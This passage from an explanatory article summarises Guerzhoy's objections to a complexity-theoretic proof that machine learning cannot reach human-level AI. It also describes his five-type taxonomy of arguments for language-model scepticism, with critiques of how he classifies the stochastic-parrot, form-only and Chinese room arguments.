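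In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a gap in the proof. The examples in Hirahara's problem can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources unrelated to people. Suppose the second part of each example is one bit of a message encrypted with a secret key. A short program that contains the key predicts that bit perfectly, but if the encryption is good, nobody can learn the program from examples. A method that learned human behaviour could still fail completely on encrypted messages. It would then not solve Hirahara's problem, and the proof would not reach the contradiction it needs.

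Another problem with the proof is that it would apply equally to tasks that machines can learn. Guerzhoy notes that the mathematics would be the same if we replaced human behaviour with the labels on photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. The same is true of deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial to learn.

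Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For example, people who play chess nearly always make legal moves. A problem can be hard in general even when many particular cases are easy. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is, as far as anyone knows, intractable in general, but there is a fast method for formulas whose conditions each mention at most two variables.

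The very low standard in the theorem also makes it hard to apply to language models. A random guess at the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000 is right once in 100,000 tries, and language models correctly predict what people wrote thousands of times more often. Van Rooij and her co-authors could answer that text is only part of human behaviour and that the theorem concerns situations of growing complexity. If so, the theorem doesn't show how badly a given model will do in situations of the size people actually face.

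Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms, so human behaviour might include some that nobody could learn from their results. But people usually need pen and paper for long calculations. The learning problem may become much easier if the data include these notes, as Malach's theorem suggests. Without them, the problem becomes artificial, like predicting encrypted messages without the key. Guerzhoy does not claim to prove that human behaviour can be learned. Proving it either way would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has produced.

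Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. He reports that van Rooij has stressed that her proof covers only sources of examples that a computer can sample efficiently. This restriction still allows sources unlike human writing, because a computer can also efficiently produce encrypted messages and strings that no person would write.

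van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) without mentioning Guerzhoy's objection. They wrote that "sooner will the sun die out" than machine learning will create human-level AI. In a footnote, they accept that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on "well-circumscribed tasks". They do not say where such tasks end, so the theorem can't tell us whether translation, medical diagnosis or open conversation is beyond a language model. What it does establish is that some patterns that are easy to compute are infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

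### Sorting the sceptics' arguments

Skeptics of language models often leave unclear what kind of limit they are claiming. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts their arguments into five types by the proposed reason a language model can't produce language as well as people do.

| Type | What the argument says about human-level language | An example Guerzhoy gives |
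|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncomputable | No Turing machine can produce it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
| 2. Intractable | A computer could produce it only with impossible amounts of time | Jerry Fodor's argument that human thought requires working out which facts are relevant |
| 3. Unlearnable | A practical program for it exists, but models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
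| 4. Not representable | Language models lack the capacity for it | The comparison of language models with n-gram models |
| 5. Category error | Producing it is not a computation at all | Noam Chomsky's claim that true intelligence requires moral thinking |

Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many of the arguments reduce to type 3, even when they seem stronger. Yann LeCun, for instance, has argued that language models lack a model of the world. Since a large enough neural network can represent such a model, the dispute is about whether it can learn one from text.

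This finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy classifies claims. He normally assigns claims that a language model cannot produce a certain output to type 4. He assigns claims that it lacks a certain mechanism to type 3, because large networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. Many sceptics claim that a mechanism is missing, so many of their arguments fall under type 3. The rule is reasonable, though, because a transformer that can write out intermediate steps can express any computation that fits in its memory.

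Guerzhoy also thinks that type 2 arguments are awkward for anyone who believes that physical processes produced human beings. If producing creatures that talk were intractable, he argues, then either a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false or our evolution was almost impossibly lucky. His objection to the Ingenia theorem suggests another explanation, that the problem is hard in general but the case on Earth was easy.

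Guerzhoy places the stochastic-parrot argument in type 4 because he takes the phrase to compare language models with n-gram models, which cannot add numbers of arbitrary length. If he is right about the comparison, the argument is wrong about transformers, because with some weights they can add such numbers when they can write out the steps. But the 2021 paper describes language models as stitching together sequences without any model of the world or of the reader. Under Guerzhoy's own rule, a claim that a mechanism is missing belongs in type 3. On that reading, the argument is about what training produces, and experiments like the one with Othello provide direct evidence about it.

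Guerzhoy puts one part of Bender and Koller's form-only argument, the prediction that text-only models will get facts about the world wrong, in type 3, and another part, the claim that such models cannot learn meaning, in type 5. Neither type fits well. Type 3 is for arguments that learning would take too much data, but Bender and Koller said the amount of data was irrelevant because text lacks the necessary information. Type 5 doesn't fit because they can't have thought that meaning is beyond computation altogether, since they allowed that a system trained on more than text could conceivably learn it. Their argument needs its own type, for abilities that can't be learned from any amount of a certain kind of data.

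Guerzhoy does not assign the Chinese room to any of his types. It does not fit types 1 to 4, which all imply that a language model will fail to produce human-level language, because Searle assumed that his room would produce it. Guerzhoy defines type 5 by the claim that producing language is not a computation. Searle thought that understanding was more than computation, but he held that a computer could simulate everything a speaker does. The Chinese room would fit type 5 only if Guerzhoy replaced "producing" with "understanding", and the argument would then no longer imply that a language model will fail at anything.
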